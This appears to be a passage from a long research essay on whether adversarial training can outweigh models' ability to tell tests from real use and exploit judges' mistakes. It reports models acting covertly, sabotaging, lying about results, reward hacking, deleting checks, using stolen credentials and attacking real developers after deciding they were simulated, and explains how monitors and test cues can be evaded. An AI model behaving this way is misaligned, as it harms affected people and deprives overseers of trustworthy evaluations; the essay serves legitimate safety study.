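The models in *Sleeper Agents* could tell a real opportunity from a fake one because only the real one came with a tag. Outside such experiments there is no tag, so a model has to judge from many weaker signs. Karnofsky's hope that a model will distrust every apparent chance to misbehave depends on models being bad at telling the two apart, whereas Cotra's argument depends on their being good at it.

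### What indistinguishable tests would require

A model can't distinguish a test from a real opportunity if everything it can observe is about as likely in one as in the other, which keeps K in the earlier calculation close to 1. Long tasks make such a test harder to build because the effects of independent cues multiply. If an agent comes across 20 independent details, each 1.5 times as likely in a real opportunity as in a test, K is about 3,300. Real cues overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller, but a model can still recognise a test from its combined details even when each step looks plausible.

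OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some of the cues that capable models notice: inconsistent responses from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. High stakes can also be a cue, because users seldom give a model the means to switch off its own oversight. News or software that is older than it should be can be another.

A model can also run checks to tell whether it is being tested. For example, it could request a digitally signed copy of the current time from a public server. Testers cannot forge the signature, but they could fetch a genuine signed response and pass it on. Answering more of these checks with real data makes the test more convincing, but the connection to the outside world also gives the model more chance to do real harm.

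Recognising a test and recognising real use are different abilities. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, describe a misaligned model that misbehaves only when it has positive evidence that it is in real use, and otherwise behaves as though it were in a test. They call the ability to recognise real use *deployment awareness*. Such a model could pass every test even if it were poor at recognising tests. Nobody has measured deployment awareness rigorously, so most of the evidence concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be in a test.

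### What a model writes, encodes and does

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, or search its activations for a pattern that differs between tests and real use. They can also change a single cue and see whether the model behaves differently. These methods often produce different results.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the policy research institute IAPS, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who read only what the model wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

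Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the methods on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the resulting activations gave them a direction, v:

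$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big[a(x_i^{\text{real}})-a(x_i^{\text{test}})\big],\qquad s(x)=\frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Here a(x) is the list of activations in one layer at the last word fragment of prompt x. The score s(x) is high if the model processes the prompt as it would process one from a real user.

The team then scored ordinary chatbot conversations and questions from an honesty test. In every model, the score from at least one layer was higher for the ordinary conversation in more than 70% of random pairs, against 50% for guessing. Scores from some layers did worse than guessing. The two kinds of prompt also differ in style and subject, so the score may partly reflect those differences rather than a concept of being tested.

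The models rarely mentioned being tested. A language model judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty questions the lowest possible score for stated awareness of a test. Prompts whose activations looked more test-like were hardly more likely to lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models a random direction in the activations correlated just as strongly with stated awareness.

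Still, when the team pushed activations along the direction towards the test side in two of the model families, the models' stated awareness of being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, the distinction was already present before any training as an assistant. A model can therefore begin to learn the difference from ordinary text, before anyone rewards it for spotting tests.

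### Training models not to act covertly

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train covert behaviour out of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers used these actions as a stand-in for scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else.

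The researchers trained against only one kind of covert action. Each training scenario gave the model a task and a rule, and the model could finish the task only by secretly breaking the rule. They wanted it to refuse and tell somebody about the conflict. To stop the model from learning to refuse everything, they added nearly identical scenarios in which it could resolve the conflict honestly.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described the method in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The team first gave the model a written list of principles, beginning with a ban on covert action and strategic deception, and collected runs in which the model reasoned from the principles and behaved well. The team then trained the model to imitate those runs without showing it the list. After that, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's actions but not its reasoning.

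The test set was much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 scenarios that other researchers had built separately. It covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and lying about results, among other things. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Hobbhahn's team read the reasoning in every flagged run and counted only unambiguous cases. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double all the figures.

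A roughly thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is better than training on one kind of failure usually achieves. But as Hobbhahn pointed out, the models might have learned to be honest only when a situation looked like a test of honesty.

Some evidence supported this. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the proportion of runs in which a model stated that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. These increases are too small to explain the whole drop in covert action. If o3 had acted covertly in every run in which it mentioned a test, its rate would still have been at most 4.9%, far below the 13% before training. The same reasoning gives at most 5.8% for o4-mini, compared with 8.7% before training. Suspicions that the models never wrote down could account for more of the change.

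OpenAI also tried the training on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, including ones where a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. Deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figure is not directly comparable with the thirtyfold reduction, but OpenAI suggested that awareness of the tests might be one reason the improvement was smaller.

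### Adding and removing the suspicion

The researchers next edited the models' reasoning to find out whether suspecting a test affected behaviour. In runs where a model had mentioned a test, they removed the mention and had the model continue until they had a version with no sign of that suspicion. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%, according to Hobbhahn's talk. When they inserted remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into runs that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%.

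Both changes show that the models behaved better when their reasoning mentioned a test, but not how they would behave if they fully believed a situation was real. Removing a sentence may leave the same suspicion in the activations, in which case 24% is too low. An inserted remark may also influence a model less than a conclusion it reached from the evidence.

Awareness of being tested also grew in an experimental OpenAI model that had no safety training. Its stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. In some scenarios, the model looked for the program that would score it before looking at the task. Hobbhahn thought earlier training might have rewarded this habit by accidentally leaving scoring files accessible. But he also expected awareness to develop without such accidents, because knowing the purpose of a task is almost always useful.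 A developer therefore cannot prevent it just by doing less adversarial training.

In one experiment, the team trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a hypothetical GPT-5, then applied the anti-scheming training. This removed most of the covert sabotage, and the model sometimes announced its sabotage instead, but testers could still find cases where it acted in secret. In another experiment, further training on programming used more than 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training, but covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

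All of this relied on reading the models' reasoning, which is not always easy. Hobbhahn said that o3 mixed ordinary English with words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" used in ways nobody could explain, and that one transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. The tests themselves became harder to interpret with the next generation of models. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model stated that it was in a test in 54% of runs by the strictest measure and 80% by the next strictest. Hobbhahn said he no longer knew what to conclude from its good results.

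### Awareness in the models of 2026

By late 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 was considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure is not comparable with the 4.5% for o3, because considering a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. It also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would get the same score.

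Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported in November that the model had been more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic had already stopped calling the risk "very low" for the previous version, citing incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests.

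*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect of a single cue on Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. The experiment used a programming task that tempted the model to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

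This experiment was small and used one blunt cue, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On most of peralice's other tasks with planted temptations, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated. But it did exploit unintended weaknesses in an ordinary benchmark task. One would expect this pattern from a model that recognises planted temptations, but it doesn't prove that recognition was the cause.

In the best comparison with real use, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined in November 2026 whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Unexpectedly, all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2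 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. So recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the researchers caution that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

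### Making tests harder to recognise

A developer can make tests more realistic by starting from real use. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. If the task involves tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a copy of the code files and a record of what the tools returned in the original session. Each model can then act differently from the original model without affecting anything real.

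The simulation becomes harder to sustain as the model moves away from the recorded session. If the model opens a file that nobody opened originally, or runs a program that is new to the simulator, the simulator has to make up a response, and an inconsistency may reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

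Real conversations also contain few opportunities for the serious misbehaviour that adversarial training most needs to cover. A model often has a chance to skip a test or exaggerate a result, but rarely to take control of a data centre. OpenAI therefore has other AI agents alter tasks and search for rare failures. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. The more an agent changes the original task to create such an opportunity, the less the scenario benefits from being based on real use.

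Another approach changes how the model processes the test rather than the test itself. Researchers find the direction in the model's activations that separates tests from real use, then steer the activations towards real use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need enough access to models to do this, because reading a model's reasoning cannot reveal awareness that the model does not write down. It cites the alignment evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in which testers used such steering. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos acting as though it recognised tests, without any sign of this in its reasoning.

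Results on open-weight models suggest that steering is not yet dependable. Heidari and colleagues increased the models' stated awareness of being tested by pushing activations towards the test side, but pushing them the other way did not consistently reduce it. The models rarely mentioned tests without steering, so there was little to reduce. Strong steering also made one model return empty responses. Mishra and colleagues showed that steering can put a model into a state that no text would produce, so the model may behave differently in a real situation.

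Steering might also fail against a model that waits for proof that an opportunity is real before it misbehaves. Such a model doesn't need to believe it is in a test to behave well, so suppressing that belief would not change its behavior. Testers would have to make the model confident that the opportunity was real, and they could not be sure they had succeeded if it merely stopped mentioning tests.

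### Mistaking the real world for a test

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well models could break into simulated company networks. It gave them access to the open internet and had some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided that two unconnected software developers were part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real project, created fake accounts to vouch for the code and emailed the developers to press them to accept it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The code was rejected, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

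At one point the model had written that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it had simply been confused. They went back to just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding statements that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no harm.

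After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people and was outside the task, but it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it did so in every run the team observed. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. For example, it concluded that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers use such files. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and found no equally bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. They describe this as consistent with "motivated reasoning", in which a model convinces itself that it is allowed to do what it was already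 going to do.

These follow-up runs were simulated, so a model that said so was correct, and its attacks there are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a recognised simulation as important evidence, because in the original attack the model also said its targets were simulated, when they were real people.

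Anthropic found a similar pattern in four other incidents. An outside company had built hacking exercises and told Claude that it had no internet access, but the access had been left open by mistake. In one exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials stolen from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to faulty set-ups, because Claude had kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless.

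When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the exercise without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to recognise these results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model sometimes noted in its reasoning that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. It stopped only when it saw unambiguous evidence of the real internet.

The other incidents had less in common. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that it had access to a replica of the whole internet, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. In reruns it usually kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, so better recognition of reality would not have prevented its mistake.

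A separate Anthropic report from October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, concerns Claude's actions on real websites. It is less directly relevant to this problem because in most of those cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

### Suspicion as a safeguard

Karnofsky hoped that a model unsure whether an opportunity was real would hold back. In the July incidents, a model used the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. Doubt gives a model a reason for caution if it thinks someone may be judging its conduct, but removes one if it thinks it is in an exercise where the only aim is to succeed and nobody can get hurt.

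Evidence from other models fits this distinction. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the reconstruction of the UK AISI incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment evaluation. In OpenAI's comparison, correct guesses about what was being tested were also associated with better behaviour, and incorrect guesses with worse behaviour. A model that always suspected a test would therefore be safer only if it usually thought the test was of its conduct.

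Adversarial training could help to produce that kind of suspicion. If trainers penalise an attack even when the model has written that its target is simulated, the model should learn not to use that as an excuse, at least in situations like those in training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment scenarios to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of reruns of one such incident, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, and only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Nobody knows, therefore, how much safer these two models would be in a real incident.

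A developer could also try to strengthen the model's doubt by making real use look more like a test. Brazilek and Ornament propose this and call it "environmental doubt". It lowers K because a detail that appears in tests stops identifying them once it also appears in real use. Developers control some of those details, such as the wording of instructions and the names of tools, but not the news, the answers from outside servers or what the model discovers for itself. More doubt could also encourage the carelessness seen in July, unless the model had first learned to behave well in simulations.

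Current models are far from suspecting a test everywhere. In the OpenAI comparison, none of the six models mentioned a test in more than about a quarter of real cases, which were ordinary programming tasks. But a real chance to disempower people would probably look much more like a test, since models meet many staged temptations and few real ones. The safeguard might therefore work better for the opportunities that matter most than it does for everyday tasks, until a model finds a check that testers cannot fake.

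How long that would take is unknown, but the trend is unfavourable. Hobbhahn said that realism "has always an expiration date", and in peralice's experiment the effect of one line about testing changed greatly between two successive versions of the same model. A developer might also get no warning that the doubt had ended, because a model that had become certain an opportunity was real could go on passing every test, as it had when it was unsure. Opus 4.6 recognised more tests than its predecessor but mentioned them less, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

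## Can the search make up for rewards given by mistake?

A mislabelled reward is a reward that a judge mistakenly gives to behaviour the trainers did not want. Karnofsky describes a model that writes a program and also quietly corrupts the test environment, so the program seems to work better than it does. A judge who misses this will score the work highly. Training then strengthens whatever led to the score, including the tampering, and the model may learn more generally to look for tricks the judge won't notice.

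Careful judges make such mistakes too. Cotra points out that a judge with a false belief will mark a model down for correcting that belief. She imagines the Catholic Church of the 1400s training a model that has discovered the Earth goes round the Sun. Judges also see some results more easily than others. A model that manages a supply chain could raise its score by improving daily efficiency, which its managers can see, while neglecting protection against rare shortages, which they will not think about until one happens.

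Adversarial training leaves mistaken rewards in place and adds new situations in which similar behaviour earns a penalty. Karnofsky hoped this would help make up for the judge's mistakes. His skewed penalties, which are larger for misbehaviour that is hard to detect, might also help, because the penalties for the few cases a judge catches could then outweigh the rewards for the many it misses.

### Why honesty can at best tie

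Cotra's argument compares a model that is always honest with one that plays the training game, manipulating the judge whenever that would earn more reward and being honest otherwise. The two earn the same reward in situations where both are honest, and the manipulator earns more in the rest. Over the whole of training, the honest model can therefore never earn more than the manipulator, and it earns as much only if there is no situation in which the model could see that manipulation would earn more. If even a few such situations remain, the highest-scoring strategy is to keep looking for them.

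Better judges reduce the number of these situations but probably won't eliminate them. The *Appendices* to Cotra's argument consider a scheme in which well-informed people score how a model treats less informed ones. For example, people who know the Earth is round would score its answers to people who think it is flat, so the model would learn not to humour the flat-earthers. But some group has to be the best-informed the company can hire, and the model could behave as though that group were judging every conversation. Using judges with many different biases might cancel some of them out, but not a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as a weakness for flattery.

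The argument compares the totals correctly, but it assumes that the manipulator never misjudges its chances. A real model will sometimes try to manipulate a judge who catches it, and an adversary can increase the penalty for those errors. The argument also assumes that training finds the highest-scoring strategy, but a model that never tries manipulation won't be rewarded for it.

### What the offset depends on

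Suppose a model gets 1,000 chances to manipulate its judge during training. In 50 of them, manipulation would fool the judge and get a reward of +1. In the other 950, the judge would catch it and give −1. The model gets 0 whenever it doesn't try. A model that always manipulates scores 50 − 950 = −900, so training soon discourages manipulation. But a model that can partly tell when the judge would be fooled might manipulate in 40 of those 50 cases and in only 10 of the other 950. It would then score 40 − 10 = +30, which is more than the 0 it would get by never manipulating.

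An adversary now adds 5,000 staged chances, all of which the judge catches. If the model falls for these at the same rate as before, about 1.05%, it loses roughly another 53 points and ends up at −23, so honesty now scores higher. However, the added cases also train the model to tell which chances are rewarded. If it learns to act on only 0.1% of those that aren't, it scores about +34, slightly more than before the search.

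In general, the manipulator's score is

$$hM - fL\,(C+A)$$

where M is the number of chances on which the judge would be fooled, C is the number it catches in ordinary training, A is the number the adversary adds, and L is the size of the penalty. The model acts on a share h of the chances that pay and a share f of those that don't. Manipulation beats honesty when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{L\,(C+A)}{M}$$

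The left side measures how well the model times its misbehavior. It is 76 for the original model and 800 for the model whose error rate has fallen to 0.1%. The right side is 19 before the search and 119 after it.

The table gives the manipulator's score after different changes to the original example, assuming it still acts on 80% of the opportunities that are rewarded.

| Change | Acts on 1.05% of chances that don't pay | Acts on 0.1% of them |
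|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | +39 |
| 5,000 adversarial cases | −23 | +34 |
| Penalty of 5 instead of 1 | −10 | +35 |
| Judge corrects 40 of its 50 mistakes | −2 | +7 |
| Judge corrects all 50 | −11 | −1 |

Larger penalties and more adversarial cases both increase the total penalty for each of the model's errors. This works well against a clumsy manipulator but hardly at all against a precise one, where only correcting the judge makes much difference.

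The adversary can do better than these figures suggest if its cases closely resemble the 50 rewarded by mistake, because the model will then confuse the two more often. Building such cases requires knowing roughly where the judge goes wrong, for example that judges tend to favour flattery, even without knowing which past verdicts it influenced. However, models are becoming better at recognising staged situations, which would lower f for the cases the adversary adds.

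### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users, and the model learned to misbehave selectively. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The model behaved almost entirely harmlessly at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

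The team then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement, and gave the model background information that identified them. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mistaken rewards can therefore be rarer than the 5% in the worked example and still shape behaviour, provided the model can recognise where they occur.

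As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed general examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The examples had nothing to do with vulnerable users, so the model could learn from them without changing how it treated those users. An adversary that staged conversations with vulnerable users would have been a fairer test of whether adversarial training can make up for mistaken rewards.

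They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter the training data by removing conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was worse at recognising.

The users were simulated, and the model was small and is now old. Williams and colleagues also describe a study from the same year in which Carson Denison and colleagues asked whether models that learn flattery go on to tamper with their own reward. Denison and colleagues trained models on a carefully designed series of tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases.

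In November 2025 Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* gave more reason to worry about small mistakes. According to a summary by Ward, Hu and colleagues in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the study suggests that a model that learns to exploit loopholes in its reward, known as reward hacking, can develop much broader misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage of research. A follow-up, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), tried to prevent this by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, but found that this did not protect the model.

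If mistaken rewards spread in this way, adversarial training has more kinds of misbehaviour to remove, but the adversary can also find them on more inputs, including some where the judge is reliable.

### Penalties and the judge's blind spots

The worked example assumes that the judge catches every case the adversary adds. In practice, the search leads to a penalty only when the judge recognises the misbehaviour. If the adversary gets the model to mislead the judge and the judge misses the deception, training either leaves the behaviour unpenalised or rewards it again.

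Ward and colleagues tested what penalties do when a judge has a known blind spot. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model also returned the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught every replaced check and none of the other cheats.

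Without a penalty, the model replaced the check on most puzzles. With a penalty, it completely stopped replacing the check and learned to delete the rule instead, which it did on about 26% of puzzles, up from 1.6% before this training. The size of the penalty made little difference. This form of cheating had an f of zero, so neither L nor A could affect the model's score. The monitor detected no cheating, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was solved.

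The team found the same pattern in six simpler settings with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for inserting "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor recognised all these words except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers led the model to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six settings, leaving flagged answers out of training also led to cheating, almost all of which the monitor could not detect.

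Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties would fail like this, and their monitors followed simple rules. The researchers did not measure how often penalties fail this way with the judges that developers use.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models on rewards of +2 for a lie that a detector missed, +1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. If the detector catches a share t of lies, indiscriminate lying earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t, which is more than the truth earns only if t is below one third. Their detector could be set to catch from about 35% to 99.8% of lies, so a model that lied indiscriminately would have gained little or nothing. But some of the trained models lied more than 85% of the time. They had evidently found lies that the detector, or the reward model trained on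 its outputs, tended to miss.

Training produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original, mostly honest behaviour. A method that learns from a fixed set of answers gives the model little chance to discover new lies, and it kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of detection. Cotra's argument shows which strategy would score highest, but training does not always reach that strategy.

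### Random mistakes and patterned ones

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether the model can predict them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared judges that make random mistakes with realistic judges. Qwen3-4B began cheating in their three settings without being prompted to, whereas earlier work, including Anthropic's 2025 study, had needed to prime models to cheat.

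In the programming setting, the model earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, but it could cheat by overwriting the tests. If a judge checks each attempt for cheating, is right 90% of the time with random errors, and deducts 3 points when it flags an attempt, cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time at the point when cheating usually began to spread, so they would earn an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, including the penalty for false accusations. Honest attempts therefore earn more even though the judge misses one cheat in ten, and they would do so as long as the judge is right more than about 83% of the time.

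Simulated judges that made random errors, at 90% and even 70% accuracy, prevented cheating at least as well as realistic judges that were equally or more accurate before training. Most runs with the realistic judges ended in cheating. The model had learned what the judge, a larger language model, would accept. For example, 29% of its cheating answers ended with a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a judge, and the judge was more likely to miss the cheating in those answers.

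The same arithmetic explains why easier problems help, since they raise the reward for honest work without changing the reward for cheating. When the team replaced some hard problems with easier ones, the share the model could solve at the start rose from 20% to 49%, and the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%.

Halving the usual penalty did nothing to stop the cheating, and larger penalties suppressed it better. But when the team doubled the penalty and scaled it with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. In those runs, the model was learning to satisfy the monitor at the expense of the task.

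The team's medical setting resembles the original problem most closely, because it rewards flattery by mistake. Patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for matching a doctor's answer and 0.5 points for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. It learned to agree with patients even though correct answers earned more reward. A stronger judge, a stricter threshold and easier questions reduced this flattery to the level of a model trained without the mistaken reward, with no loss of accuracy. In a third setting, where the model wrote biographies and earned reward for invented details, similar changes to the judge cut the cheating rate by 86 percentage points.

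### Finding the judge's mistakes

Adversarial training can help a judge catch misbehaviour it would otherwise miss, because whoever stages a situation knows the truth about it. An ordinary user of the booking assistant cannot tell that a booking has failed, but a tester who caused the failure can penalise every false claim of success. If the model cannot tell staged failures from ordinary ones, these penalties should also discourage it from lying about ordinary ones. This is probably the best argument for Karnofsky's hope, since the search then improves the judging as well as adding penalties.

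In an especially simple version, *Shallow Beliefs* used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct solution fails such tests, so a model that passes them has almost certainly cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a general way to plant a bug in an existing task so that a program can check whether the model exploited it. The bug has to suit each task, and the method works poorly on complex tasks that already have bugs. It is also sometimes unclear whether the model meant to cheat, since it may open a file out of curiosity.

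Test cases with known answers are harder to create for advice about policy or a company's long-term risks. A tester can plant an error in a set of accounts, but cannot easily create a situation where the best economic policy is beyond dispute. Judges are also more likely to reward a persuasive argument for the wrong answer in these areas.

Developers can also re-examine work the judge has already approved. Karnofsky proposed auditing random pieces of work with perhaps 100 times the normal effort, and revisiting early training with AI help that was not available at the time. If auditors examine 1% of all work with 100 times the usual effort, the total effort spent on judging doubles, and they have about a one in three chance of finding at least one of 40 manipulations. If a trick earns +1 whenever nobody audits it, the penalty for discovery must exceed 99 for the trick to lose reward on average.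 This is the reasoning behind skewed penalties, but it works only if the auditors can recognise the trick.

Karnofsky thought a bad audit result would probably mean that the training methods needed fundamental improvement, so he did not want Magma simply to penalise what the audit found and carry on.

Examining only suspicious work takes less effort than examining everything. In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, the lie detector sends the answers it flags to more expensive reviewers. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model that works through a computer's command line, describes excluding confirmed cheating from the training data and flagging suspicious cases for further review. Both approaches miss anything that raises no suspicion, and the results of Ward and colleagues show that undetected cheating can grow when only the detected cases are excluded.

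A different AI judge may not help much either. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. If judges share weaknesses to this extent, adding a second judge provides less protection than its accuracy on its own would suggest.

Examples of the actual cheating were more useful. The team trained a monitor on the model's internal activations, using answers from three earlier runs in which the model had cheated. When they repeated those runs with the monitor in place, cheating never became common. The monitor also suppressed cheating in new runs. But in those runs the model's activations shifted in ways that lowered the monitor's scores, so the model was learning to evade detection even while it behaved well.

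### Giving the judge an opponent

A judge could also get help from a second AI that looks for flaws in the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using as the judge a weaker model that had no access to the correct answers. With the judge alone, the Gemini model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

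The team then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept most of its accuracy as training went on. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by a model trained on the correct answers.

The critic looks for flaws in answers, so it can catch mistakes that adding more inputs would not. But it can also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a good explanation. Mathematics suits this approach because a critic can point to a specific wrong step. Nobody knows whether the method would also expose subtle manipulation.

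### Limiting what a mistaken reward teaches

Ward and colleagues proposed a method that leaves the rewards unchanged and controls which part of the model learns from them. They add two groups of new units to the model. When the monitor flags an answer, training changes only one group; otherwise it changes both. After training, they delete the group that learned from the flagged answers. Because the monitor never affects the reward, the model earns no extra reward by evading it.

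On the arithmetic puzzles, the model replaced the check on up to 38% of attempts during training. After the deletion, it almost never cheated in any way, and its success rate on puzzles where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The undetectable cheats never became common, perhaps because the model was already earning full reward from the detectable one. The method can fail if undetected cheating has too little in common with the detected kind, and it sometimes removes useful skills along with the cheating.

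Another approach is to change the instructions. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced these puzzles, added a line to the training prompts that pointed the model towards the loophole, and removed it afterwards. Two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the line and almost never without it. Ward and colleagues found that this kind of instruction reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. A model trained this way also has something close to a backdoor, since it has learned to cheat when a certain instruction is present.

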